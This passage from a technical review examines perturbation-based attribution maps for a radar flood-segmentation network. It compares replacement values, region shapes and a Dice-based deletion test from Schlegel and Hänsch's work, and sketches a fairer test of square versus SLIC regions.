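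Comparing the shapes at equal area is also not fully fair. A 32-pixel square across the river removes 320 pixels of water. A SLIC region of the same area that follows the river exactly removes 1,024 pixels of water, or about a kilometre of river. If the SLIC region scores higher, the extra water could be the reason rather than the better border. The average in the score also leaves out different pixels for each shape.

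### How the replacement changes the map

Every replacement in this task resembles water, land or neither, and the network reacts to the resemblance. Another early paper, Schlegel and Hänsch's *Survey of Perturbation Approaches for Explainable ML in the Context of Flood*, lists the values for one image, in the scaled units that the network receives:

| Value | VV channel | VH channel |
|---|---|---|
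| Mean of land | 1.439 | 1.457 |
| Mean of water | −1.639 | −0.815 |
| Channel minimum | −6.272 | −4.244 |

The minimum is dark like water, but so dark that it differs from typical water more than land does. In the 2026 study, the network still tended to treat a patch of this value as water. Nearly all regions got positive scores, and land scored higher than water in every kind of scene. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to the patch, which stands out sharply against bright land and disrupts the network's prediction. Someone who saw only the maps would conclude that the network recognises water mainly from the land around it.

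With the background mean, the signs of the scores changed from scene to scene. Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the scenes into five groups:

| Group | Share of water | Scores of water regions | Scores of land regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Extremely high | Negative | About zero or positive |
| II | High | Positive | Negative |
| III | Moderate | Negative | About zero or negative |
| IV | Low | Negative | About zero or negative |
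| V | Extremely low | Positive | About zero or negative |

They suggest that replacing water in group I removes bright or rough spots that had counted against the prediction, while in group II it removes clean, dark water that had supported it. That is possible, but the new patch could also cause the change by making the remaining water stand out more. As they noted in both earlier papers, the method can't distinguish the effect of removing the old values from the effect of adding new ones.

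The contrast between the groups also comes partly from how the groups were made. Schlegel and Hänsch grouped the scenes by eye, on a plot that places similar scenes close together. The plot is based on seven properties, three describing the water in the image and four describing the scores in maps made with the background mean. The grouping therefore separates scenes with positive water scores from scenes with negative ones. The existence of both kinds of scene is still a finding.

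Replacing regions with random values from the surroundings or with patches from other images gave maps much like those made with the background mean. Most of the collection is land, so on average both replacements look like land.

Shuffling the pixels keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. The maps produced with shuffling highlighted shorelines and narrow rivers, where it scatters water pixels among land pixels. In group II, shuffling gave water negative scores and land positive ones, the reverse of what the background mean gave for the same scenes.

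Whether the map highlights shorelines also depends on the shape of the regions. Shuffling a square on a shoreline mixes the two classes, whereas shuffling a SLIC region that follows the bank would leave the border intact, because the region contains only one class. Schlegel and Hänsch shuffled only squares. With well-fitted SLIC regions, the shorelines would probably fade from the map, even though the network would be the same.

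### The deletion test

Schlegel and Hänsch tested the five replacements by deletion, removing the highest-scoring regions first. Initially they filled the removed regions with random noise, but the network labelled the noise as water wherever it was. In the final test, they replaced water pixels with the image's mean land value and land pixels with its mean water value. Excluding images with a lot of cloud left 44 test images, an average of about nine per group.

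They measured the output with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between predicted and labelled water, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 if there is no overlap. They expected a faithful map to make the score drop early, level off and perhaps rise again when regions that disturb the prediction disappear, so they considered a medium area under the curve good.

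- **Channel minimum:** The area was typically above 0.7. The Dice score stayed near 0.8 at first and fell only when the test reached the water. In group I that happened after about 60% of the regions had gone, and in groups III and IV after 85% to 95%.
- **Background mean and the two similar replacements:** The area was about 0.6 to 0.7 in groups I, III and IV. In group II the score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of deletions, and in group V it fell about as far within the first 10%.
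- **Shuffling:** The area was near 0.7 in groups I and II and near 0.3 in the other three.

Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps ranking water above land agree better with how the network works. But the test's design favours such maps, because the Dice score, as the formula is written, counts every pixel in the attribution area, including those the test has replaced. Turning water into land therefore lowers the score directly, whether or not that water helped the network label anything else. Using a copy of the network's own water mask as the map would also make the score collapse early.

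The maps and the test therefore measure different things, because the maps leave out the altered pixels. A region of land could help the network recognise a nearby river, but a map that showed this would score little better on the test. Schlegel and Hänsch doubt the good result for shuffling, which they think may reflect broken shorelines rather than information the network uses.

The test also used only one order of deletion and one kind of filling. Blücher and colleagues found that changing either can change how methods rank. The test filled water with the same land value that the background-mean maps use, which may give those maps an advantage.

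### What a test of the shapes would need

The deletion test compared replacements only on 32-pixel squares. (The paper's text says the squares do not overlap, but the captions say they do.) It did not compare squares with SLIC regions, or one size with another. The preference for superpixels is based only on how the maps look.

A test of the shapes would start by making two maps of each image with the same replacement, one from 256 squares and one from about 256 SLIC regions. It would delete pixels in both orders, as Pihlgren and Främling did for photographs, and use holes of both shapes for each map. It would leave some water pixels undeleted and measure the output only at those pixels, because the scores describe effects outside the altered region. SLIC regions with random scores would be a baseline that follows the banks but contains no information about the network.

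With ten altered images in each deletion sequence, this would take about 26,000 runs for the 44 images, not counting the random baseline. Making maps of only six images with 8-pixel squares takes almost as many.

### What applies to photographs

Scores also depend on region size in photographs, and comparing regions of equal area is a problem there too, because a SLIC region that follows a snake or a lamp post removes far more of the object than a square of the same area. Shuffling would also affect a square that crosses an object's edge more than it would affect a superpixel inside the object.

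The close fit between SLIC regions and the evidence is less likely to carry over to photographs. The border between dark and bright in a radar image is often also the border between the classes, but colour-based borders in a photograph, such as those of LIME's superpixels, can miss the feature that the classifier uses.

The scores for the flood maps also differ in meaning from those for a photograph classifier. They leave out the altered pixels, so a stretch of river can score zero even though the network labels it correctly from its own pixels. A photograph classifier has a single output for each class, so there are no altered pixels to leave out, and hiding a dog's face removes evidence that counts directly towards "dog".
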